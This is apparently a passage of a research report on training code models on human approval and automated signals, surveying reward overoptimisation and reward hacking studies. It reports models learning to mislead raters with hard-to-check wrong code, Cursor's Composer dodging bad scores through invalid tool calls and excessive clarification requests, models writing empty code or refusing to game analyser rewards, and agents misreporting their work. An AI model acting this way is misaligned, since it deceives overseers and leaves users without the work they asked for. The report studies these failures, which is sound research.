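With both methods, the gold score rises, peaks and falls, while the smaller reward model's own score generally keeps climbing. The gold score returns to its starting value at twice the peak distance with best-of-n sampling and at about 2.7 times the peak distance with reinforcement learning (own calculations). Larger reward models and more labels gave better results. A drift penalty worked much like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

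The straight-line selection calculation can't produce such a peak. If approval is true quality plus independent, normally distributed error, selecting for approval partly selects for error, but quality still rises. The fall in quality after the peak must have another cause, such as rare outputs that the reward model badly overrates.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are common, with a 49% chance each and true quality of 0.9 and 0.6. The reward model ranks these two correctly, so it would look reliable in a small sample of ordinary outputs. The third has a 2% chance and a quality of only 0.4, but the reward model scores it highest. Average quality is 0.74 with no selection and 0.84 when the reward model picks from four outputs. It falls to 0.76 with 16 outputs and 0.47 with 100, because the bad output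 is increasingly likely to be among the candidates (own calculations).

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) found similar curves when it checked responses chosen by best-of-n sampling against known correct answers instead of a gold model. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Lowering the scores of responses that were unusual for the reward model kept accuracy on the mathematics problems at 81.1%. The language model was small, with 3 billion parameters, so these figures may not carry over to the strongest systems.

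Training a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, and that correcting for response length didn't remove the decline. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), such methods can overoptimise before completing one pass through the training data. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward rose during training while its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

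The 2022 curves don't show how far human approval departs from true quality, which is the problem that matters most here. Gao and colleagues treated the gold model as the truth, but it had itself learned from people's preferences. In Wen and colleagues' terms, the experiment measured a gap between $R^{\text{train}}$ and $R^{\text{human}}$. Any gap between $R^{\text{human}}$ and true quality $R^*$ is additional, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. More labels from the same raters won't reveal a weakness that those raters can't see.

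### Stack Overflow editors don't train against reviewers

The edits that Mondal and Roy measured involved very little optimisation of this kind. An editor usually writes one version of a change and submits it. Nobody generates hundreds of versions, predicts which one reviewers will like best, and trains the editor on the result. Some editors do adapt to the site's incentives, for example by making many small changes to earn badges, but they adapt slowly and haphazardly compared with a training run.

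Reviewers also reject few suggestions. If approval were normally distributed and reviewers accepted the top 84.33% of suggestions, the accepted ones would average only 0.28 standard deviations above the mean in approval, about a sixth of the shift from choosing the best of 16. If the correlation between approval and security were -0.2, security would fall by 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 0.35 when choosing the best of 16 (own calculations).

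Edit outcomes can therefore show that people overlook a kind of fault, but not what happens when a model learns to exploit that. The 2.8% of snippets that gained a security warning doesn't predict how a model trained on approval would perform. Such a model could do much worse, because training searches for whatever gets approved, or better, because its developer may have chosen more careful raters.

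Raters' error rate on ordinary code may understate how often they will miss faults after a model is trained on their approval. If they wrongly approve 10% of the faulty programs a model writes before training, they may approve a larger share afterwards, because training reinforces the faults they missed. Testing this requires training a model on approval and then checking its code independently.

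### When approval is still a good objective

Approval works well for qualities that people judge correctly, because selecting for approval also selects for quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that, for normal distributions, pushing a proxy ever higher keeps raising the true goal if the goal varies more than the proxy's error. This holds even though the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks towards zero among the most extreme cases.

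Rare, very large errors can undo that guarantee. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that a proxy can become negatively correlated with the goal when its errors follow a power law, which makes huge errors far more common than a bell curve does. It suggests keeping at least the top 14% of options, even when the overall correlation is 0.99. By the same rule, choosing the best of 16 would require a correlation of about 0.998 (own calculation), far higher than people judging code can achieve. The rule is a precaution against bad cases, and light selection often helps even when the correlation is much weaker.

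A developer can limit the damage by stopping training early or penalising drift from the starting model, but neither corrects the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the drift penalty "a last-resort hedge" for this reason. Knowing when to stop is hard because the approval score may still be rising after true quality has peaked. The developer needs a measurement that isn't part of the reward, such as a security audit of code sampled during training.

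Small steps are safer if the developer also changes what the reward covers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small improvements in a proxy raise true utility if the proxy includes the attributes that currently offer the most value for the resources they use. Once those have improved, other attributes may offer more value, and the developer then has to update the proxy. The proof assumes the optimiser never reduces an omitted attribute without gaining something in return. A model that happens to write insecure code for no benefit would break that assumption.

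Giving raters more information addresses the problem more directly. In Lang and colleagues' theory, $G_{\text{obs}} = G$ when the rater can see everything relevant, so the agent gains nothing by hiding a failure. For a coding agent, that could mean showing raters the full error log along with the finished program.

General suspicion is a poor substitute for this information. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 20% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. If the rater assigns a probability of 0.6 to a hidden failure, stopping looks worse than it is, and RLHF favours attempting the installation and leaving any errors visible. The attempt has a true value of -1, compared with 1 for stopping (own calculation, again with $r = 5$).

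Lang and colleagues also tried correcting the reward model for what the rater couldn't see. The corrected version found the best policy in three of four small simulations, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. But the correction requires knowing what the rater believes about the parts they can't see, which preference labels don't record.

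## What happened when code models were trained on approval

A model trained on Stack Exchange votes learned to write longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues followed Hugging Face's StackLLaMA method and trained a reward model on 100,000 pairs of technical answers ranked by votes. They then used reinforcement learning to train a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters to write answers that the reward model scored highly. Its average answer grew from 203 to 257 tokens (words or parts of words).

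The votes favoured length only slightly. The longer answer won in 59.6% of the pairs, where 50% would mean length made no difference. The reward model relied on length much more heavily. Its scores for different answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.55 with length. Singhal and colleagues think reward models fall back on length because it is easy to learn. In most of the pairs that their reward models learned confidently, the longer answer had won. When the models were confidently wrong, they had usually picked the longer answer.

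Longer answers account for only part of the gain in reward. The researchers sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Improvements among answers of similar length accounted for 53.4% of the gain, compared with only 2% on a set of general questions that people had rated. This may be because the technical answers were already close to the maximum length, which left little room to raise the reward by making them longer.

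| How the model produced its answers | Average length in tokens | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 203 | 50% |
| Trained on votes | 257 | 58% |
| Trained on length alone, with a target of 250 tokens | 252 | 59% |
| No further training; longest of eight answers | 249 | 57% |

Rewarding length alone did as well as training on the votes. The judges in the last column were simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, and they may also have favored long answers. But they didn't judge by length alone. When the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, the resulting model wrote only 148 tokens on average, and the annotators preferred it to the standard vote-trained model 57% of the time. By this measure its answers were better, even though its reward model predicted votes less accurately, at 61.9% instead of 70%.

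Nobody ran the code in these answers or scanned it for weaknesses. Wen and colleagues later said the experiment produced lengthy responses of reduced quality, but the annotators preferred the longer answers to the starting model's. The extra length could be padding or useful explanation, as with the code that grew longer in Stack Overflow edits.

### Wrong programs that raters approved

Wen and colleagues came closer to measuring how approval affects code, because they had real people judge the programs and checked those judgements against a full set of tests. They taught DeepSeek-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model, to imitate correct solutions to competition problems, then trained it by reinforcement learning. The ten students, with their ten-minute limit, judged programs from before and after the reinforcement learning without knowing which version had written them. They earned $9 for a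 fully confident right answer and $1 for a fully confident wrong one.

After the model was trained on approval, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, but correctness barely changed. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. If correctness had stayed exactly the same, nearly all of the extra approval would have gone to wrong programs (own calculation). The false positive rate, measured on problems that both versions of the model got wrong, rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

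The students spent an average of 558 seconds on each program from the trained model, compared with 540 before training, and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. They usually approved the wrong programs with 75% confidence rather than 100%, which suggests they had some doubts. With only ten raters, the rise in error rate was barely significant (p = 0.049), though nine of the ten got worse.

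The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test a student wrote, while wrong programs from the earlier version usually failed the first test. In one case, the earlier version's program passed 58.3% of the full test suite and the trained model's passed only 26.8%. The earlier version's program had a separate function for checking a condition, which made its mistake easy to find. The trained model's program put everything into nested loops and `if` statements, so the student relied on tests, and the program passed all of them. Across the sample, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity. They were also less likely to contain the obvious faults that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

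Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the raters' tests. A simpler possibility is that it learned to pass the easiest cases. In training, the researchers simulated raters by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The student raters also wrote simple tests, so a model that had learned to pass the easiest cases would pass many of theirs without being able to predict what people would test.

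The reward did not directly use human judgement, so the experiment is as much a warning about thin test suites as about raters. It is relevant to approval because real people made the same mistakes as the two tests.

The researchers also trained a version on all the tests, and the students judged its programs for 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the two-test reward. The students' confidence also matched the programs' correctness better. Because the better reward avoided most of the damage, reinforcement learning alone evidently doesn't make wrong programs convincing.

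### Flaws in the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that bugs may have produced a large part of these results. They published the critique in the 2026 blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, after trying to build on the original code. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but argue that this setup was too unrealistic to show how often that happens in practice.

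The most serious bugs affected a separate experiment, in which a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. The code cut the stories so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. In those cases it could earn reward only by sounding convincing, because the reward model saw none of the story and couldn't check the answer.

Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in the version of the story experiment whose reward model was trained on general chat preferences. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

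That is strong evidence against the original story result, but it doesn't show that the bugs caused all of it. The critics write that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking they had reproduced, meaning that reward rose while accuracy fell. But in a follow-up run, they cut the stories short again while keeping the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the reward hacking didn't return, so the change of model or prompt must have mattered too. They didn't repeat the human study, so they don't know how often people would have approved the corrected model's wrong answers.

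The programming experiment had milder versions of the same problems. Its code cut off roughly 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. A model given only part of a problem may have little chance of passing the harder tests, and a tight limit could push it towards dense code that people find hard to read. These flaws could explain part of the rise in complexity and perhaps part of the rise in false positives. The critics measured the cuts but didn't train a corrected programming model. They wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect in the programming experiment.

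The original researchers replied that popular training software commonly cuts text, and that many companies can't afford to train on long inputs. They said they had deliberately withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read a long article. That is a fair description of some real raters. The researchers stand by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accept that people can disagree about where to draw that line. However, the paper didn't mention cutting the text or withholding the stories, and readers needed to know about both to judge how natural the setup was.

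The comparison with the model trained on all the tests is the best reason to keep the programming result. If that run used the same code, as seems likely, it had the same cut-off descriptions and length limit but still misled raters much less, so the cuts can't explain the difference, though they may have made it larger. The experiment still supports the claim that a reward covering only simple cases can make wrong programs harder to catch. The rise from 29.6% to 47.9% is not a reliable estimate for other models, particularly as both versions had only 7 billion parameters and wrote solutions to puzzles.

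### Training autocomplete on accepted suggestions

Companies that make coding tools can train on a much larger approval signal, because every suggestion their users accept or reject is a judgement. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next change and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, -0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, its expected reward is

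$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making only suggestions that have at least a 25% chance of being accepted. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code. The company releases a new version to users, collects their responses, and trains on them. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so users accepted about the same number of suggestions as before. GitHub's *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* reports the same pattern in two of three releases of a similar feature, Copilot's next edit suggestions.

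| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | -21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | -18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | -24.5% | +26.5% | -4% |

The last column is this report's own calculation, based on the assumptions that the published changes are relative and that the old and new models had the same number of chances to make a suggestion.

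Showing fewer bad suggestions is an improvement, because each one interrupts the programmer. If Tab's acceptance rate had started at 25%, for example, rejections would have fallen by 28% (own calculation). But a higher acceptance rate doesn't mean that the model writes better code, and a company could raise the rate just by having the model make fewer suggestions. Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2* makes this objection, with the example of a model that can raise its rate by making a suggestion only once an hour, when the next step is obvious. Cognition instead held the frequency of suggestions constant and tried to increase the total amount of code that users accepted.

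*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) shows that a filter can raise the acceptance rate while hiding useful code. The researchers trained a model to predict which suggestions Copilot users at Microsoft would accept, then calculated the effect of hiding the least promising 52.9%. Users would have rejected 91.3% of the hidden suggestions. The researchers estimated that the acceptance rate would have risen from 22.5% to 45.6%, which they call an overestimate. The same figures give a rate of about 38%, and users would have lost about a fifth of the suggestions they had accepted (own calculations).

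Choosing *which* suggestion to show by its predicted acceptance creates a different problem, because it often favors fragments. A programmer is more likely to accept one correct line than seven lines that might contain a mistake. The researchers used their acceptance model to choose how much of the correct solution to show for 164 Python problems. When the programmer had already written a line or more, a piece from the first fifth of the solution scored highest in over 60 problems, and a single token scored highest in at least 40. This bias did not appear when the model had only a description of the task. The researchers had trained the model only on Copilot's suggestions, so some of the bias may have come from what Copilot tended to offer.

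GitHub had the same problem with Copilot. The company originally optimised it for the highest acceptance rate, which GitHub's *The road to better completions* says can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that users accept and keep. An early version trained by reinforcement learning then made its suggestions too long, padding them with comments that added text without doing more of the programmer's work, until GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

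Despite these problems, user behaviour can be a useful training signal. Augment Code's *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (2024) reports that learning from how developers edit code improved the company's completion model as much as doubling the model's size. The company used its own benchmark and gives few details, but the benchmark tested how accurate completions were rather than how often people accepted them.

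Reviewed code can also be poor training data. GitHub first trained its next-edit model on internal pull requests, but the model often suggested nothing and performed worse than one without the extra training. Pull requests show finished changes, so the training data contained little of the half-written code that people want help with. GitHub got better results from a smaller set of recorded editing sessions.

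### Training a coding agent on users' reactions

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar system for Composer, the model behind its coding agent, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues). The company says it turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it on benchmarks and releases a new version as often as every five hours. This supplements training in simulated coding sessions, which can reproduce a programmer's computer more easily than the programmer's behavior.

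| What Cursor measured | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | -3.13% |
| Response delay | -10.3% |

Cursor tested the new version against the old one on real users, which is good evidence that users reacted a little better to it. But the metrics are the company's own, and none of them measures security or maintainability. Cursor also doesn't say how long an edit had to last to count as staying.

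Composer also learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. An agent calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally left invalid calls out of the training data, so these failures never counted against the model. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as bad outcomes.

The model also learned to ask the user for clarification instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Asking is sometimes right, but the reward did not discourage asking too often, and the share of responses containing edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the decline and changed the reward.

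Both tricks follow from how the Tab reward is scored. When an attempt is likely to fail, it scores below 0 on average, so the model does better by doing nothing, which scores 0. This is deliberate for autocomplete, because the programmer can keep typing, but it means that an agent asked to fix a bug may not do the work.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed with real users than in a simulated test, because people who want to finish their work will object. They compare each attempted hack to a bug report. Their two examples only partly support this, because the model was exploiting how Cursor counted the model's failures, and Cursor could see the symptoms in its own records. If the model exploited something that users don't notice, such as a missing permission check, nobody would complain and the metrics might even improve. This is more likely because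 Composer usually gets user feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and many faults take much longer to appear.

Models can also exploit rewards that come from tests instead of users. To train Composer 2.5, Cursor removed features from working codebases, asked the model to rebuild them and used the existing tests as the reward. The company reports that creating such tasks on a large scale led to unexpected reward hacking.

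### Accepted suggestions and faster work

Approval might still show which model helps people work faster, even if it is weak evidence of code quality. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The RealHumanEval* with 243 programmers, most of them students. They randomly assigned participants to work alone, with autocomplete or with a chat assistant, and gave them 35 minutes to solve as many short Python tasks as they could. A later group used GPT-4o.

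| Model | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat answers copied | Time per task compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 9% | 29% | 10 seconds longer |
| CodeLlama 34B | 5% | 27% | 64 seconds shorter |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 35% | 78 seconds shorter |

People accepted fewer suggestions from the larger CodeLlama model than from the smaller one, even though the larger one seems to have saved them more time across autocomplete and chat combined. A developer who chose between the two by acceptance rate would have picked the worse assistant.

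The researchers conclude that programmers' preferences don't correlate with their performance, but three models are too few to establish this. GPT-3.5 came first on both measures, and the gap between 5% and 9% could be due to chance (p = 0.19). The clearest evidence for their conclusion comes from the chat assistants. Participants finished tasks 22.8% faster with the larger CodeLlama than with the smaller one (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%), but they didn't copy its code more often. None of the assistants significantly increased the number of tasks people completed.

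Over half of those who commented on the larger model's autocomplete said that it lacked context, and some of its suggestions were in the wrong programming language. Its chat version took about ten seconds to answer, twice as long as the others. These problems lowered people's approval of the model, but it still saved them time. Acceptance did match how helpful people said the assistants were, and the literature review in *AIDev* (2026) likewise reports that acceptance predicts perceived productivity better than crude measures of output do. Direct measurements of productivity, by contrast, have given mixed but tentatively positive results.

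Acceptance also depends on who is using the tool. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to involve developers and projects with high past acceptance rates. Some people accept suggestions more readily than others, much as some Stack Overflow editors have better records than others. In training, this adds noise to the reward. If a model can recognise the kinds of code that these people write, it could also learn to make more suggestions there.

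Whether people keep a suggestion is more informative than whether they accept it, because programmers sometimes accept one just to see it formatted, then delete it. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama model remained more often than those from the smaller CodeLlama. These retention rates matched the time savings better than acceptance rates had, which supports GitHub's and Cursor's decision to count what users keep. But while programmers can discard a suggestion that doesn't fit within a minute, that isn't enough time to discover a subtle bug.

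## Signals that cover what raters miss

A test suite measures correctness much better than a rater with ten minutes, but it usually doesn't measure security, and training on tests alone can make code less secure. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for passing tests on database tasks. The share of its programs that passed all the tests rose from 65% to 87%, but the share in which an analyser found no weakness fell from 88% to 6%.

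The researchers don't explain this fall. A likely reason is that pasting a user's text straight into a query is an easy way to get the right results, and code that does this can still pass ordinary tests. There were only 85 test problems, but two smaller models ended up writing code that was about as insecure.

### Rewarding speed once the code works

Speed is one of the easier properties to add to the reward, because a computer can time a program that already passes its tests. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, did this with Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Each of their tasks comes with tests, a slow but working baseline program and a faster one by an expert. If these take $T_{\text{base}}$ and $T_{\text{expert}}$ seconds and the model's program takes $T$, the main part of the reward is the share of the gap that the model has closed, limited to between 0 and 1:

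$$E = \frac{T_{\text{base}} - T}{T_{\text{base}} - T_{\text{expert}}}$$

If the baseline takes 10 seconds and the expert's program takes 2, a correct program that takes 4 seconds scores 0.75, plus a bonus of 0.16 for beating the baseline. Matching the expert would earn a further bonus of 0.10. A correct program that is no faster than the baseline gets 0.15. Programs that fail get between -0.05 and 0.10, depending on whether they compile, run and produce output. A wrong program therefore never scores higher than a correct one, however fast it runs.

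| Reward used in training | Correct programs, out of 306 | Correct ones no faster than the baseline | Correct ones that closed at least 80% of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34 | 26.5% | 74% |
| Tests only | 153 | 36.6% | 57% |
| Running time only | 116 | 16.4% | 59% |
| Tests and speed, as above | 167 | 15.0% | 68% |

The last column is this report's own calculation. The starting model's percentages are based on only 34 programs, probably for the easiest tasks.

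The drop from 36.6% to 15.0% makes the speed reward look better than it is, because any gain over the baseline counts. Of the 142 programs that beat the baseline after training on tests and speed, 27 did so by less than 5%. If we count those as no faster, the 15.0% becomes 31% (own calculation). Jing and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for the model trained on tests only. The last column is a better guide because it ignores tiny gains, and the combined reward still does better there.

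Every version of the reward was tested with the same single random seed, so some of the differences may be due to chance. For example, removing the 0.10 bonus for matching the expert cut the number of correct programs from 167 to 122, a surprisingly large effect for such a small bonus. However, in all six training runs that rewarded speed in some form, between 15% and 22% of the correct programs were no faster than the baseline. This consistency makes the general benefit of rewarding speed more believable than any single comparison.

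The benefit was much smaller on a different benchmark, where the trained model's programs ran 3.9% faster than the starting model's on problems that both solved. The method also needs a faster program to compare against, but using correct solutions by GPT-5.4 instead of expert-written ones gave nearly as good results. Training on speed took about 8% more computing time than training on tests alone (own calculation).

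### Rewarding code that an analyser finds clean

A static analyser can score code that has no tests. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) lists these scores as a type of reward, alongside test results and similarity to a known solution, and describes them as graded feedback on properties that often go with correct and robust code.

Yao and colleagues combined an analyser with tests. Their reward is a weighted average of the share of tests a program passes and an analyser score, which is 1 if the analyser finds no problems and 0 otherwise. Code that won't run gets a reward of -1. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter model's programs passed every test with no analyser findings.

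| Reward used in training | Database tasks | Wider security tasks | Maintainability tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59% | 11% | 11% |
| Tests only | 4% | 29% | 12% |
| Analyser only | 64% | 29% | 54% |
| Both | 86% | 62% | 62% |

The combined reward clearly did best, with little loss of correctness. But the researchers used the same analysers to train and evaluate the models, so a model that had learned to exploit an analyser's blind spots would also score well. Their security analyser is deliberately cautious, so it is likely to raise more false alarms, which would push the model away from some harmless code. The maintainability tool, MyPy, checks Python code for missing or inconsistent type annotations (labels that mark, for instance, a function's return value as a number). Adding annotations is useful, but it doesn't show that the code has become easier to change in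 other ways.

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, combined several analysers into one quality score and used it as a reward to train three small models. In 159 blind comparisons between programs from one of these models and programs from a version trained without the quality score, people preferred the quality-trained model's program 78.6% of the time. This is good evidence that the model hadn't just learned to fool the analysers, but weaker evidence about security, since people may have been responding to tidier code.

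Their reward formula also shows how an analyser can push a model towards useless code. Each finding adds to a total $W$, from 0.5 for a minor remark to 10 for a critical fault, and the quality score is $1/(1+W)$. Quality counts for half of the reward, correctness for 0.3 and formatting for 0.2. A correct, well-formatted program with one medium finding ($W = 2.5$) earns $0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5/3.5 \approx 0.64$, which is less than the 0.70 earned by a well-formatted program that does nothing, if the analysers find no fault in it (own calculation).

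Correctness rose for the two larger of the three models. But the smallest model's average test score fell from 30.5% to 21.7% while its quality score went up. Under the reward formula, the gain in quality outweighed the loss in correctness (own calculation). The paper's conclusion that correctness didn't suffer is true only of the two larger models.

Other researchers have seen models exploit analyser rewards in this way. When Yao and colleagues rewarded only clean reports in an early experiment, the model wrote empty programs or nothing but comments. *PurpCode* (2025) describes a model that learned that writing no code is always "secure". Its developers then gave full reward only for secure code and 0.8 for a refusal, since a model should refuse malicious requests. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a model with less than an 80% chance of writing secure code still earns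 more on average by refusing (own calculation).

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) instead compares each program with what the model would have written before training, and penalises large changes in length or structure. This rules out empty programs, but it could also discourage a fix that needs a lot of new code. Models can game complexity metrics too, and Jackson and colleagues mention some that learn to split code into artificially small functions.

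A check does not have to be used as a reward. Yin and colleagues found that training on good examples alone was the more stable method for correctness, security and code smells. Adding preference pairs helped most with efficiency, complexity and conciseness, where a better solution than the example may exist.

### Helping raters find bugs

Developers can also keep human approval as the reward and help raters notice more. OpenAI tried this with CriticGPT, a model that writes comments on faults in code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers, described each bug, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. CriticGPT was therefore also trained on human approval, but its raters already knew of at least one bug that the critique should find.

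It competed against people from the group that rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

| Who wrote the critique | Bugs found | Invented bugs and trivial complaints | Preferred to a critique by an unaided person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Fewest | Fewest | – |
| CriticGPT alone | Substantially more | Most | 62.8% |
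| Person with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT | In between | 60.4% |

The last column covers bugs that ChatGPT made by itself. The paper uses only charts to show how many bugs were found, so the table doesn't give exact shares.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a function that opens files only inside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path started with `/safedir`, so it would also open files in a folder called `/safedir2`. CriticGPT pointed this out. It also criticized the code for opening files only for reading, though the user hadn't asked for anything else. Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include invented ones. The researchers could adjust this balance, but didn't know which setting would produce the best training data.

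OpenAI researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which weren't about code. When it flagged a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly low rating. CriticGPT clearly found problems that raters had missed. But the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, and about three quarters of the problems it flagged didn't lead to a much lower rating.

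In an experiment with known right answers, critiques from an early version of the critic model didn't significantly help contractors. They had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem passed its tests, and they couldn't run either one. McAleese and colleagues also never trained a code model on the assisted ratings, so we don't know whether better reviews lead to better code. They warn that if critics share a consistent bias, raters who rely on them could pass it on to the code model.

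OpenAI's newer reviewer can search the whole project and run code, which helped it find more serious problems with fewer false alarms. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), the company reports that its engineers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. On pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's Codex agent, the figure was 46%. So the comments are often useful, but a code change doesn't prove the comment was right, especially since Codex often helped make the change.

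Trębacz and colleagues argue that an automated code reviewer built for people should differ from one used to train models. People start to ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms, so their company accepts that its reviewer will miss some bugs. During training, false alarms don't waste anyone's time, so the company would rather catch as many mistakes as possible. But false alarms can still do harm in training, because a model may learn to write overly cautious code to avoid them.

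False alarms also become more common as the easy bugs run out. The maintainers of storaged (2026), a group of Linux storage tools, ran a model over their projects repeatedly and fixed what it found. The model found real faults, including one that made a program report the wrong error message. By the last run, it found almost no new faults, and false alarms and trivial issues seemed to outnumber them.

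### Learning from what happens to the code later

Some faults appear only when code is used, so developers can also learn from whether people keep the code, revert it, patch it or complain about it. The Qwen Team reports in *The Verification Horizon* that training on users' feedback improved its model on five internal coding benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one of them.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what people object to in 20,574 real sessions with coding agents. They used GPT-5.4 to find 16,118 episodes in which a user corrected the agent or pushed back. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

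| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% |
| Misread what the user wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% |
| Did more than the user had asked | 10.2% |
| Ran a command incorrectly | 2.9% |

An episode can appear in more than one row. Many of these complaints concern things that tests rarely cover. One user asked for a small database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent turned it into a full migration. The result could pass every test and still not be what the user wanted. Over time, a growing share of objections concerned agents failing to follow instructions or making false reports, while the share about faulty code shrank.

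No category specifically covers insecure or slow code, though some complaints about it may be counted under faulty code. Users also fix many small mistakes themselves without telling the agent, and the logs don't show these fixes.

Comparing the agent's code with what the user finally saves would reveal some of these silent fixes. Tang and colleagues cite a study of about 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into commits. But survival is an imperfect measure of quality, because people also delete good code when they change their plans and keep bad code that nobody has tested.

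Delay makes these signals harder to use. At one release every five hours, Cursor could release up to 864 new versions of Composer in the 180 days over which Xia and Miller counted bug fixes (own calculation). By the time someone finds a bug, the model that wrote it is long out of date. Jackson and colleagues prefer to train on reactions to the current version, because older data makes training harder and increases the risk of over-optimising. They expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will be judging finished work.

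The developer also has to work out which of the model's actions caused the problem. Suppose an agent makes 30 edits and one of them crashes the program a month later. A single low score for the whole session discourages all 30. Over many sessions, the good edits also appear in successful work, so the errors partly average out, but this takes far more data. A later bug fix can show which lines needed repair, although the original mistake may have been a wrong assumption about another file. Tang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause from the conversation in 27% of all episodes, or in about half of those involving faulty code.

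A reward model trained on old code to predict which lines will later need fixing could avoid the delay by scoring new code immediately. But it would still learn to treat undiscovered vulnerabilities as harmless.

### Weighted sums and gates

A developer with several signals has to decide how to combine them. A *weighted sum* lets a high score on one signal make up for a low score on another. A *gate* requires a program to pass certain checks before its approval score counts.

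Suppose two programs for a login page both pass their tests. Raters like program A better because it is shorter, but it has an SQL injection weakness. Let $a$ be the approval score from 0 to 1, and let $t$ and $s$ be 1 if the program passes the tests and the security check, and 0 otherwise. The two rules might be

$$R_{\text{sum}} = 0.6\,a + 0.3\,t + 0.1\,s \qquad\qquad R_{\text{gate}} = a \times t \times s$$

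| | Approval | Tests | Security check | Weighted sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.95 | Pass | Fail | **0.87** | 0 |
| Program B | 0.70 | Pass | Pass | 0.82 | **0.70** |

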